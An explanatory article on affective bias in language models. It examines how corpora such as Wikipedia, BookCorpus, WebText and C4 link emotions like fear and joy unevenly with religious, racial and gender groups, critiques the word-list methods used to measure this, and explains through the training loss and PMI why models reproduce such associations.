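# Affective bias in language models: how emotional prejudice in training text is learned, reproduced and amplified

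## What is affective bias in a language model?

Affective bias is a systematic difference in the emotions that a text or a language model connects with different social groups. A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. In *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy*, Kadan, Deepak P and colleagues (2023) adapted several language models to label sentences as anger, fear, joy or sadness. In one example, the sentence "Tasha fell in love with the Christian man's looks" was labelled joy, but the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" was labelled fear.

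A matched pair is two texts that are identical except for a word that names or signals a group. That word, called the target term, can be indirect, as when "Quran" signals Muslims. Sometimes a model predicts the same emotion for both texts but at different strengths. For example, "He eventually wants to become a doctor" received a joy score of 0.700, and the same sentence with "she" received 0.506.

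One pair of sentences establishes very little, because Kadan and colleagues chose theirs as illustrations and every emotion detector makes odd mistakes. The difference is systematic only if it recurs across many sentences in the same direction.

Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*, define affective bias as an "unfair or biased" association of affect with underrepresented groups, and they count positive and negative sentiment as affect. Their definition includes a judgement of unfairness, but it is easier to measure an association first and judge it afterwards. If a collection of news stories connects refugees with fear more often than it does tourists, much of that systematic difference may be accurate. Whether it is unfair depends on the facts about the group and on how someone uses the text. A neutral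 definition also covers majorities. Under it, a link between Christians and joy is an affective bias too, though it is often noticeable only when compared with the link between Muslims and fear.

### Sentiment, stereotype and toxicity

Researchers studied sentiment bias before they studied separate emotions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, used a classifier to score the model's text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and compared the scores across occupations, countries, races and religions. Anoop K and colleagues cite an example from a commercial product, Google's sentiment analyser, which gave a strongly negative score to "I'm a homosexual". Scales like these measure only valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is, so fear, anger, disgust and sadness all score near the negative end.

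A sentiment score also rates the whole text, whoever it is about. Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, therefore introduced "regard", a rating of how a text presents a particular group. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) reproduces one of their templates, in which a person "was a pimp and her friend was happy". Its regard label is negative, but its sentiment label is positive. Regard is still rated only as positive, neutral or negative, so a text that invites pity for a group and one that invites fear of it can receive the same label.

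The social psychologist Susan Fiske, in *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping*, uses the standard division of bias into prejudice, which is emotional, stereotyping, which is cognitive, and discrimination, which is behavioural. A stereotype is a belief and need not involve any particular emotion, as with the belief that nurses are women. The categories overlap when the belief is itself about emotion, as in the stereotype of the "angry black woman". *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) tested stereotypes and emotional bias separately in people and three language models, with one test for gender stereotypes, one for the valence of religions, ethnicities and sexual orientations, and one for eight emotions toward Democrats and Republicans. For word pairs such as "feminine" and "forceful", the associations that linked the two words were more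 negative in people than in Haiku, one of Anthropic's models. A model can apparently reproduce a stereotype without the negative emotion that people attach to it.

Toxicity usually means hostile or abusive language, though Anoop K and colleagues point out that it has no precise, generally accepted definition. Affective bias can appear in polite text, such as the sentence about Tasha or a series of stories in which every disabled character is sad. A model that insulted every group equally would be toxic without linking any one group to a particular emotion.

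### Who feels the emotion?

An emotion word can bear on a group in several ways. *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a collection of news headlines with emotion annotations, separates the experiencer (who feels the emotion), the target (toward whom) and the stimulus (the event that caused it). A member of a group can fill any of these roles, or none. For the study of bias, three relations need separate names:

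- **Emotion co-occurrence**: an emotion word and a group word appear in the same sentence, whoever feels the emotion. "The Quran exhibition opened in the week that fear of flooding closed the bridge."
- **Emotion toward a group**: a writer or a model expresses an emotion about the group. "People fear Muslims."
- **Emotion attribution**: a writer or a model describes what members of the group feel. "Muslims fear attacks."

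Kadan and colleagues examined training text by counting sentences that contain both a word for a group and a word for an emotion. This method counts "People fear Muslims" and "Muslims fear attacks" the same way, although the first describes prejudice and the second describes the feelings of people subjected to it. Careful newspaper reports on attacks against mosques would raise the count, and so would a pamphlet calling for such attacks. Deleting sentences to lower the count would therefore remove the reports as well as the pamphlet.

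Researchers can introduce the same confusion when they interpret a model. Kadan and colleagues found high fear scores for sentences about European Americans in one model, which they linked to white people's own fear of crime and of residential integration. They also found high fear scores for sentences about Muslims, which they linked to Islamophobia, which is other people's fear. The group is the experiencer in the first explanation and the target in the second, although both results are scores for whole sentences from the same kind of detector. Either explanation may be right, but the scores don't show who feels the fear, so the choice rests on what the researchers already know about American society. Similarly, in the pair about Tasha, she falls in love with the man, but the label "fear" doesn't show who is afraid.

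For this reason, some emotion research no longer assigns one label to each text. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) predicts emotions separately for the writer and for each other person in an event, and reports that this works better than treating the text as a single unit. *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets* (2020) tested which roles a classifier relies on by hiding the words that filled each role in five datasets. Targets and stimuli carried information about the emotion, while the experiencer looked more like a confounder, or misleading cue. A classifier that has learned "X is always happy" can ignore what happens to X, and if X is a social group, that shortcut is a biased attribution.

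A model can be biased in the emotions it attributes to a group without expressing hostility towards that group. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a member of a given group, and tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 could still recognise emotions. When answering as a physically disabled person, the model misclassified 26.5% of all emotions as frustration.

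None of the three relations requires a model to feel anything. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) warns against assuming that emotional output demonstrates subjective emotion in a machine. A model that "expresses fear of Muslims" produces the kind of text a fearful person might write.

### Why distinct emotions matter

Social psychologists have good evidence that the harm of human prejudice depends on more than how negative it is, so a sentiment score alone is not enough to measure it. Cottrell and Neuberg (2005) argue in *Different Emotional Reactions to Different Groups* that treating prejudice as a general dislike hides the separate emotions people feel toward different groups. In their account, each emotion responds to a perceived threat, whether or not the threat is real. An obstacle to what one's own group wants leads to anger and a tendency to aggress.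 Physical or moral contamination leads to disgust and a wish to expel its source. Danger to physical safety leads to fear and self-protection, and a group that cannot return help, through no fault of its own, draws pity.

To test this, they asked 235 European American undergraduates to rate nine groups on a nine-point scale, once for the emotions each group evoked and once for the threats it seemed to pose. They also computed an overall prejudice score for each group, relative to the students' ratings of European Americans. The scores for African Americans, Asian Americans and Native Americans (1.14, 0.89 and 0.76) did not differ significantly, but the emotions behind them clearly did. The same was true of activist feminists, fundamentalist Christians and gay men, whose prejudice scores were much higher (3.38, 3.37 and 2.78).

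Particular threats are less clearly linked to particular emotions. Cottrell and Neuberg predicted each emotion from four classes of threat together, using standardised coefficients, which measure how many standard deviations the emotion rises when one threat rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. Obstacles predicted anger strongly (0.58). Physical danger predicted fear (0.37), but so did obstacles (0.30). Obstacles predicted disgust as well as contamination did (0.36 against 0.35), and contamination predicted pity slightly better than inability to reciprocate did (0.20 against 0.17). The study therefore supports the claim that groups with similar overall prejudice scores can evoke quite different emotions, but it only weakly supports a one-to-one match between threats and emotions. The participants were students at one American university, and Muslims were not among the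 nine groups, so applying the scheme to fear of Muslims is an inference, though a natural one.

The emotions people feel towards a group are also linked to how they treat it. *The BIAS Map* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2007) starts from two judgements people make about a group, how warm it is and how competent it is. Judgements of warmth govern active behaviour, such as helping or harassing, while judgements of competence govern passive behaviour, such as associating with the group or neglecting it. The two judgements give four combinations.

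| How people see the group | Emotion | What they tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Admiration | Help and associate |
| Warm, not competent | Pity | Help, but also neglect |
| Competent, not warm | Envy | Associate, but also harass |
| Neither | Hatred or contempt | Harass and neglect |

The evidence comes from two correlational studies with 616 participants, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350. Emotions predicted the behavioural tendencies more strongly than stereotypes did, and stereotypes usually influenced those tendencies through emotions. Sentiment scores are least reliable for pity. A model that always writes about a group with sympathy may score well, even though its text encourages the mixture of help and neglect that pitied groups receive.

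Fear does not appear in the table. Cottrell and Neuberg had already criticised the earlier warmth-and-competence research for not analysing fear because it fitted none of the four clusters. The case for treating fear of a group as its own category therefore rests more on their study than on Cuddy, Fiske and Glick's.

Co-occurrence alone may have some effect on people. *Emotional relevance and prejudice* (2023) reviews studies in which an emotion unrelated to a group, such as disgust at something else, worsened participants' evaluation of the group. It also cites research showing that people who write against a group deliberately choose disgust words because such words produce negative attitudes. Whether text from a language model affects its readers in the same way is a separate empirical question.

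### What a language model does with text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

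Affective bias can appear in the probabilities a language model assigns to the next word. For example, a model may give "afraid" a higher probability after "The Muslim man made her feel" than after "The Christian man made her feel". If this gap recurs across many such sentences, the model associates Muslims with fear more strongly than it does Christians.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal settings, to make the actual next token more probable. This needs no human labels because the correct token is already in the text. Some older models, such as BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many bias studies, instead learned to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.

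A pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of rival answers, or automatic rewards for solving a task. The older term fine-tuning covers any further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Kadan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and three other pretrained models to detect emotions, adding an output for each of the four emotions and training the models on 8,566 labelled texts. A biased label from such a detector can come from pretraining or from those labelled texts. It also differs from a biased sentence that a chatbot writes, and current chatbots have had far more post-training than BERT or GPT-2.

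A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Each of the model's layers recalculates a token's list using the lists for other tokens around it, so "fear" has different activations in "Muslims fear attacks" and in "People fear Muslims". Anoop K and colleagues explain that earlier systems such as word2vec gave each word one fixed list regardless of context. A list of numbers can also be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, so researchers can test whether a direction in that space corresponds to a concept such as fear, and whether the activations for a group's name point partly in that direction.

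Affective bias starts when people write text that connects groups and emotions unevenly. Training fits a model to that text, and the model's activations come to represent some of the connections. Some of those affect what the model writes or how it labels a sentence, and then a person reads the result or another program acts on it. Anoop K and colleagues illustrate the early steps with the example of a religion that people wrote about in anger. A model trained on their writing could repeat the link or strengthen it. Each step needs its own evidence, because a connection can be common in the text and never reach the output, or remain in the activations after post-training has removed it from the answers. Kadan, Deepak P and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, found partly matching patterns in training text and in predictions.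 They treated the match as a hint that bias had passed from the text to the predictions, and left the causal test to later work.

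## How unevenly does training text connect emotions with groups?

Kadan and colleagues made what they believe was the first count of emotion words near mentions of social groups in the text used to train language models. They used four collections of text, or corpora. The two large ones were English Wikipedia, with about 96 million sentences, and BookCorpus, a collection of books from the web, with 91 million. The other two were samples of about five million sentences each from WebText, the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and C4, the filtered web text on which Google trained T5. BERT was trained on BookCorpus and an earlier copy of Wikipedia than the one in this study, which dates from June 2022.

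### Counting emotion words near group words

The method needs word lists for emotions and for groups. The researchers took emotion words from an existing classification and added inflected forms, such as "fears" and "fearful" for "fear". This gave 735 words: 162 for anger, 143 for fear, 222 for joy and 208 for sadness. They took target terms for the groups from earlier studies of bias and again added inflected forms. The lists for religion contain 122 Muslim, 111 Jewish and 99 Christian terms.

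A program then takes one emotion and one group at a time and goes through the corpus sentence by sentence:

1. If a sentence contains any word for the emotion, the program adds one to that emotion's total, however many such words there are.
2. If the same sentence also contains a target term for the group, the program adds one to the co-occurrence count for that emotion and group.
3. After the last sentence, the researchers convert each group's four co-occurrence counts into percentages.

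"The imam was happy but nervous" would add one to the count for Muslims and joy and one to the count for Muslims and fear. If $n(e,g)$ is the number of sentences that contain both a word for emotion $e$ and a term for group $g$, the published figure is

$$\text{share}(e,g)=\frac{n(e,g)}{n(\text{anger},g)+n(\text{fear},g)+n(\text{joy},g)+n(\text{sadness},g)}$$

Each percentage is therefore one emotion's share of a group's emotion co-occurrences. A fear share of 23% for Muslims doesn't mean that 23% of sentences about Muslims mention fear, because the calculation leaves out every sentence without an emotion word. In the C4 sample, at most 11% of sentences contain one of the 735 emotion words. Two groups could have the same shares even if people wrote about one of them in emotional terms ten times as often.

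### Muslims, Jews and Christians

The widest gaps are between religions. In the C4 sample, fear accounts for 23.09% of the emotion co-occurrences for Muslims, 19.70% for Jews and 9.33% for Christians. In the WebText sample, joy accounts for 25.06% for Muslims, 27.53% for Jews and 47.54% for Christians. The table compares these shares with each emotion's share in the whole corpus, which is calculated from the totals Kadan and colleagues give for each emotion.

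| Emotion and corpus | Whole corpus | Muslim terms | Jewish terms | Christian terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, Wikipedia | 13.40% | 17.03% | 16.05% | 9.81% |
| Fear, BookCorpus | 22.75% | 21.42% | 16.44% | 14.65% |
| Fear, WebText sample | 19.19% | 36.00% | 28.39% | 16.66% |
| Fear, C4 sample | 11.75% | 23.09% | 19.70% | 9.33% |
| Joy, Wikipedia | 44.59% | 36.47% | 41.93% | 51.94% |
| Joy, BookCorpus | 43.42% | 44.53% | 40.77% | 51.12% |
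| Joy, WebText sample | 49.56% | 25.06% | 27.53% | 47.54% |
| Joy, C4 sample | 69.99% | 44.28% | 45.75% | 68.05% |

Dividing a group's share by the share for the whole corpus gives a rough measure of how unusual the group is. For Muslims and fear in the C4 sample, the ratio is 23.09 to 11.75, or about 2. The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. A PMI of 0 means no link. In base 2, the PMI is about 1 for Muslims and fear and about −0.3 for Christians and fear.

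By this measure, web text about Christians is fairly ordinary. In both web samples, joy's share around Christian terms is within about two percentage points of its share in the whole corpus. Text about Muslims and Jews stands out, with much less joy and much more fear than usual.

BookCorpus differs from the other corpora in that fear's share for Muslims is slightly below its share for the collection as a whole. It is still higher than for Jews or Christians, as in the other corpora, but the gap between Muslims and Christians comes from unusually little fear around Christian terms. A strong link between Muslims and fear therefore appears in the two web samples and, to a lesser extent, in Wikipedia, but not in all the text that models learn from.

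Anger follows another pattern. In all four corpora, its share is higher for Jews than for Muslims or Christians. In the C4 sample, the share is 13.49% for Jews, 11.19% for Muslims and 6.22% for Christians, compared with 5.89% in the sample as a whole.

### Race and gender

The gaps for race are far smaller. In Wikipedia, no emotion's share differs by more than a quarter of a percentage point between African American and European American terms. The largest racial gap in any of the four corpora is about three points, for joy in BookCorpus (44.01% for European Americans and 41.07% for African Americans). The gap for joy between Christians and Muslims reaches almost 24 points.

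The shares for men and women differ by at most about four percentage points, and the direction varies by corpus. Kadan and colleagues conclude that joy occurs mostly with men, which is true of WebText (44.25% for men, 40.01% for women) and, by a point, of BookCorpus. But the two shares are identical in Wikipedia, and in the C4 sample joy's share is higher for women (61.28%) than for men (57.76%).

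These small gaps don't show that the text connects emotions with the groups evenly, because many of the target terms have other meanings. The African American list includes "black", "diamond", "precious" and "Asia", while the European American list includes "hunter", "frank" and "American". A sentence about a black car or a deer hunter isn't about either group, and enough such sentences would make the shares for the two groups more alike.

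The list for non-binary people is more seriously flawed because it includes "castrated", "posturing", "celibate" and insults such as "limpwristed", but not "nonbinary" or "transgender". Kadan and colleagues report that fear's share is highest for the non-binary group in all four corpora, but with such a list, that result is very weak evidence of how people write about non-binary people. It also rests on few cases. In the C4 sample of almost five million sentences, the group's four emotion shares (6.02%, 16.87%, 55.42% and 21.69%) are exactly what 83 co-occurrences would give.

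### What the counts include

The lists for religion have similar weaknesses, which probably widen the gaps. The preprint by Kadan and colleagues reproduces them in full. Muslim terms include "Taliban", "ISIS", "Qaeda", "jihadist", "Afghanistan" and "al", which also occurs in "et al.". Christian terms include "Christmas", "Santa" and "carols", and Jewish terms include "Holocaust" and "Auschwitz". Among the emotion words, "threat", "terror" and even "terrific" count as fear, and "great" and "hope" count as joy. So "Have a great Christmas" adds to joy for Christians, and "The Taliban threat grew" adds to fear for Muslims, although neither sentence describes how anyone feels about ordinary Christians or Muslims.

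The method also ignores grammar, so "Nobody needs to fear Muslims" counts as fear just as "Everybody fears Muslims" does. A sentence about Israeli fears over Iran counts for both Jews and Muslims, because "Israeli" and "Iran" are both target terms, and the count doesn't show who fears whom.

Topic also affects the counts. A newspaper that covers a war in Afghanistan for twenty years will publish many sentences in which "Kabul" appears near words about fear, however fair its reporters are. The published percentages don't separate topic from attitude. A recount using only words for people, such as "Muslims" and "Christians", would show how much of the gap comes from the word lists, and comparing articles on the same subject would help separate topic from attitude in the rest.

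The counts are still evidence of a real pattern. A model learns from these sentences, including the ones about the Taliban, and has no other source of information about Muslims. But a model can learn different associations for different words, so it is uncertain how far a link between "Taliban" and "threat" carries over to "Muslim".

It is also unclear whether the researchers' program worked as described, because the published algorithm contains an error. The algorithm uses a flag to record that it has found an emotion word. It sets the flag to false before the first sentence but never resets it for the next one. The same version appears in the preprint and in Kadan's doctoral thesis, *Textual Affect* (2023), which includes the study.

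Taken literally, this version would count every sentence that mentions a target group, such as Muslims, as a co-occurrence once an emotion word had appeared anywhere earlier in the corpus, even if the sentence itself contained no emotion word. Since words for all four emotions appear early in any large corpus, a group's four counts would be nearly equal and each share would be close to 25%. But the actual shares for Christians in the C4 sample range from 6.22% for anger to 68.05% for joy, so the program that produced the figures almost certainly did reset the flag, and the mistake is probably only in the printed version.

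Kadan and colleagues applied the same count to SemEval-2018, the 10,030 labelled tweets they used to fine-tune their emotion detectors. Fear accounts for 75% of the co-occurrences for Jews and joy for the other 25%, but four sentences would be enough to produce those figures. Anger accounts for 52.17% for African Americans and 22.55% for European Americans, which the researchers describe as a highly imbalanced association. The racial shares could come from as few as 46 co-occurrences for African Americans and 102 for European Americans. With so few cases, a handful of tweets about one event could change the result. The imbalance may still matter for a detector trained on these tweets, but it is poor evidence of how people write in general.

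### Sentiment toward Jewish and Arab people in C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched C4 for a difference in sentiment. They first had UnifiedQA, a question-answering system built on T5, choose between two ethnicities in each of 294,000 questions, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Its choices favoured "Jewish" 67.1% of the time and "Arab" 37.0% of the time, placing them near opposite ends of a list of 15 ethnicities.

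The researchers then collected every paragraph in C4 that contained "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted the positive and negative words in it. Of the sentiment words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The counts were large (3.4 million and 1.2 million words), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, its size depends heavily on the word list. The list that the researchers considered most robust gave the gap of 7.5 points, while two others gave gaps of 2.0 and 1.4.

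The sentiment of the words near a group's name also depends on who published the text. In *New York Times* articles, 74.0% of the sentiment words near "Jewish" were positive, as were 69.5% of those near "Arab". In Al Jazeera articles, the figures were 42.5% and 42.8%. Each comparison rests on only a few thousand words, but the difference between the outlets is many times larger than the difference between the groups. The most likely reason is topic, since Al Jazeera reports a great deal on conflict in the Middle East.

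Dodge and colleagues state that they didn't show a causal link between the text and UnifiedQA's answers. Their measure also misses something that separate emotions reveal. In the C4 sample that Kadan and colleagues used, joy's share is almost the same for Jews and Muslims, but fear's share is higher for Muslims and anger's is higher for Jews. ("Arab" is one of the Muslim target terms in that study, though most Muslims are not Arabs.)

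### From nearby words to regard

Researchers can also go beyond counting words and judge how each passage presents the group. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, did this for more than three million English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. They searched for 97 keywords for groups of people. They then used one classifier to filter out uses that didn't refer to a person, such as "Asian cuisine" and "blind date", and another to label the passage's regard for the person as positive, neutral or negative.

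Like the ratio above, their basic score for a word $w$ and a group $a$ divides $p(w\mid a)$, the probability that the word appears in a sentence mentioning the group, by its average across comparable groups. This ratio alone is not very informative, because the words that scored highest for "Arab" were mostly names and nationalities, such as "Palestinian", "Syrian" and "Lebanon".

The researchers therefore added a second ratio for regard. It divides $p(r\mid w,a)$, the probability of regard label $r$ when the word and the group appear together, by the average for the three labels. The final score is the lower of the two ratios:

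$$\min\left(\frac{p(w\mid a)}{\text{average over groups}},\ \frac{p(r\mid w,a)}{\text{average over regard labels}}\right)$$

A word ranks high only if it is both unusually common near the group and unusually likely to come with that kind of regard. For "Arab", the top words with negative regard now included "terrorist", "assaults" and "bomb", while those with positive regard included "generosity" and "hospitality". A corpus can contain both hostile and flattering stereotypes of the same group. Udagawa and colleagues checked the score against SeeGULL, a collection of known stereotypes about nationalities. The 100 highest-ranked words under the new score included nearly twice as many of the listed stereotypes as those under the basic score, for both positive and negative stereotypes.

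White people had the most negative regard of any group in the race and ethnicity category, at over 20% of sentences. Typical words were "supremacist" and "racists". Writers often mention that someone is white only when race is part of the story, and many of those stories are about racism or crime, so the figure doesn't show that web authors dislike white people more than anyone else. The sentences that mention a group are not a fair sample of what people write about its members, which also affects the fear counts for Muslims.

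Classifying text by regard also doesn't fully separate victims from culprits. The top words with negative regard for "Black" included "cops", "shot" and "breathe". "Breathe" probably comes from reports of Black people who said they couldn't breathe while police restrained them. The word list alone doesn't show whether those passages also describe the victims badly or whether the classifier sometimes treats violence against a person as a negative description of that person.

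The classifier's accuracy is hard to judge independently because Udagawa and colleagues trained it on labels from Mixtral, an open language model, and tested it against labels that Mixtral models had also checked. Its high overall F1 score of 0.91 (a combined measure of precision and recall) mainly reflects how well it reproduces Mixtral's judgements. The researchers acknowledge that those judgements may be biased, which matters more because they also use the labels to remove some negative sentences. Regard labels also don't separate fear from anger or contempt.

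### Filtered and synthetic text

Developers usually filter web pages before training on them, and filters can remove some groups' text more than others'. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation, many of which discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage without being offensive.

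*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. One, a list of banned words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Another, which kept only pages resembling high-quality web text, removed 33.1% of mentions of Western women and 44.6% of mentions of Western men. The study didn't measure emotions in the remaining text, so it isn't clear whether filtering makes fear a larger or smaller share of the emotions expressed around any group. Either could happen if a filter removes both abuse and reports of abuse.

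Some newer training text comes from language models. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to generate pretraining text for Indian languages, examined machine-written Hindi text in the style of textbooks. Words scored above zero if they were more closely associated with Islam and below zero if they were more closely associated with Hinduism. The Hindi words for "terrorist" (0.081) and "extremist" (0.131) leaned toward Islam, while "spiritual" (−0.168) and "holy" (−0.105) leaned toward Hinduism. There were exceptions, as "aggressive" leaned slightly toward Hinduism (−0.031) and "peaceful" very slightly toward Islam (0.012). Most of these words describe traits, not emotions, but "terrorist" and "extremist" suggest a threat, which people tend to fear.

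Outside researchers can't repeat these counts for the largest commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent developers don't release their filtering methods or the filtered data. Audits therefore depend on open corpora. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used the training text of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and found that stereotyped word pairs more common in the text tend to be stronger in the models. However, it counted stereotypes in general, not emotions.

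## How does training turn uneven text into learned associations?

Counts like those of Kadan and colleagues describe an imbalance in text, and a model learns that imbalance because of how pretraining measures error. The measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text.

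### Why a model copies frequencies

Imagine a corpus of only ten sentences, which differ in the man's religion and in the last word:

| Sentence begins | Ends in "afraid" | Ends in "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| "The Muslim man made her feel" | 4 | 1 |
| "The Christian man made her feel" | 1 | 4 |

Suppose a model reads "The Muslim man made her feel" and gives "afraid" a probability of $q$ and "happy" the rest, $1-q$. Its average loss on the last word of these five sentences is

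$$L(q)=-\frac{4\log_2 q+\log_2(1-q)}{5}$$

If the model gives the two endings equal probability ($q=0.5$), the loss is 1.00. At $q=0.9$ it is 0.79. The loss is lowest, at 0.72, when $q=0.8$, which is the share of these sentences that end in "afraid".

The same holds for any context and any number of possible tokens. Let $p(w\mid c)$ be how often token $w$ follows context $c$ in the text, as a share of all the times $c$ occurs, and let $q(w\mid c)$ be the model's probability. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

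$$-\sum_w p(w\mid c)\log_2 q(w\mid c)=-\sum_w p(w\mid c)\log_2 p(w\mid c)+\sum_w p(w\mid c)\log_2\frac{p(w\mid c)}{q(w\mid c)}$$

The first term after the equals sign depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies in the text. A real model only approaches this minimum, because its parameters and training are limited.

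A model that ignored religion, and so treated the two men alike, would have a higher loss. Five of the ten sentences end each way, so the best it could do is give each ending a probability of 0.5, and its average loss would be 1.00 instead of 0.72. Training therefore moves the model towards using a group's name whenever the name helps to predict the next word.

The loss also has no term for whether the training text is accurate. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary in *Nature Computational Science*, describes the objective as predicting the most probable words "with no regard for the truthfulness or correctness" of the training text. Even if all ten sentences came from one novelist writing about one frightening character, the best probability for "afraid" would still be 0.8.

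Frequencies in text can differ a lot from frequencies in the world. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled documents about 220 occupations from Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI used to train OLMo 7B. They looked for gendered words in the sentences that named each occupation. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. Women's share was lower than in American employment statistics, so a model that matched this text perfectly would underestimate how many of these jobs women hold in America.

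### PMI and indirect associations

The previous section compared each group's emotion shares with those of the whole corpus, which is a form of pointwise mutual information. The general formula for a group word $g$ and another word $w$ is

$$\text{PMI}(g,w)=\log_2\frac{P(g,w)}{P(g)\,P(w)}=\log_2\frac{P(w\mid g)}{P(w)}$$

Here $P(g,w)$ is the probability that a sentence contains both $g$ and $w$, and $P(g)$ and $P(w)$ are the probabilities that it contains each word. In the toy corpus, five of the ten sentences contain "Muslim", five contain "afraid", and four contain both, so their PMI is $\log_2(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.68. For "Christian" and "afraid" it is about −1.32.

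The right-hand form of the equation connects PMI to the loss, because $P(w\mid g)$ is close to what a well-trained model has to estimate. A word with a high PMI in the text should therefore have a raised probability in the model. But the model predicts each token from everything before it, so it can also use word order, which PMI ignores. It can give "afraid" one probability after "The Muslim man felt" and another after "The Muslim man made her feel". This means a model can, in principle, learn emotion attribution and emotion toward a group separately, even though a co-occurrence count mixes them.

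Real sentences rarely repeat word for word, so a model needs more than a table of contexts and frequencies. It uses the same parameters for every sentence, and it can lower the loss on many at once by giving similar activations to words that occur in similar surroundings. A model can therefore learn a link between two words that never appear together.

Suppose the toy corpus also contained "The Muslim man prayed at the mosque" and "Yusuf prayed at the mosque". No sentence contains both "Yusuf" and "afraid", so their PMI is minus infinity. But if training gives "Yusuf" activations close to those for "the Muslim man", the model will also raise the probability of "afraid" after "Yusuf made her feel". Names, cities, foods and clothes can acquire a group's associations in this way.

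The sharing also works in the other direction, so sentences about the Taliban can affect what a model predicts after "Muslim". The effect should shrink with enough text, because a model that treats a militia and a religion alike makes worse predictions.

### When the associations appear

If the argument from the loss is right, a model should learn common associations early in training, along with the basics of the language. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tested this on more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints covered both pretraining and post-training, and 275 of them came from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

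The researchers used two collections of stereotypes. StereoSet contains pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". CrowS-Pairs contains 1,677 pairs of sentences, most of which differ in the group they name. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability, so 50% means no overall preference. A third, multiple-choice test was of little use because the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question.

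In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. These are its CrowS-Pairs scores:

| Point in training | All pairs | Religion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 20.7% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 34.2% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8%) | 58.1% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 44.1% |

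Almost two thirds of the overall rise had happened by step 10,000. The score rose with the model's ability to predict the last word of a story passage. Across pretraining checkpoints, the correlation between the two was 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 for StereoSet.

The religion scores are harder to interpret because they never reach 50%, which taken at face value means the model prefers sentences that go against religious stereotypes. Even the untrained model, which had learned nothing about any religion, appeared to have this preference, scoring only 20.7%. An untrained model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, and because the score adjusts for length in characters, the score probably favours long words that take up a single token, such as "Christian" over "Muslim". The rise of more than 20 points is therefore better evidence of what the model learned than the final level is. The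 level also depends on the benchmark. Across 25 other models in the same study, the average religion score was 64.2% on StereoSet and 44.5% on CrowS-Pairs.

To connect the scores with the text, the researchers calculated PMI for the words in each pair, counting two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For the sentence about Italy, the measure would be

$$\Delta_{\text{PMI}}=\text{PMI}(\text{Italy},\text{lazy})-\text{PMI}(\text{Italy},\text{diligent})$$

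A positive value means the stereotyped link is stronger in the text. The researchers then tested whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference on sentences with higher values, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start of training. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both tests, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. It rose quickly, then stayed fairly steady through the rest of pretraining and post-training.

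The argument from the loss predicts this correlation, but other explanations are possible. Text in which "Italy" often occurs near "lazy" may also contain longer arguments that Italians are lazy, and the model may learn from those instead of from the word pair. The researchers offer the frequency explanation as a conjecture that their results support.

### Chance and the choice of text

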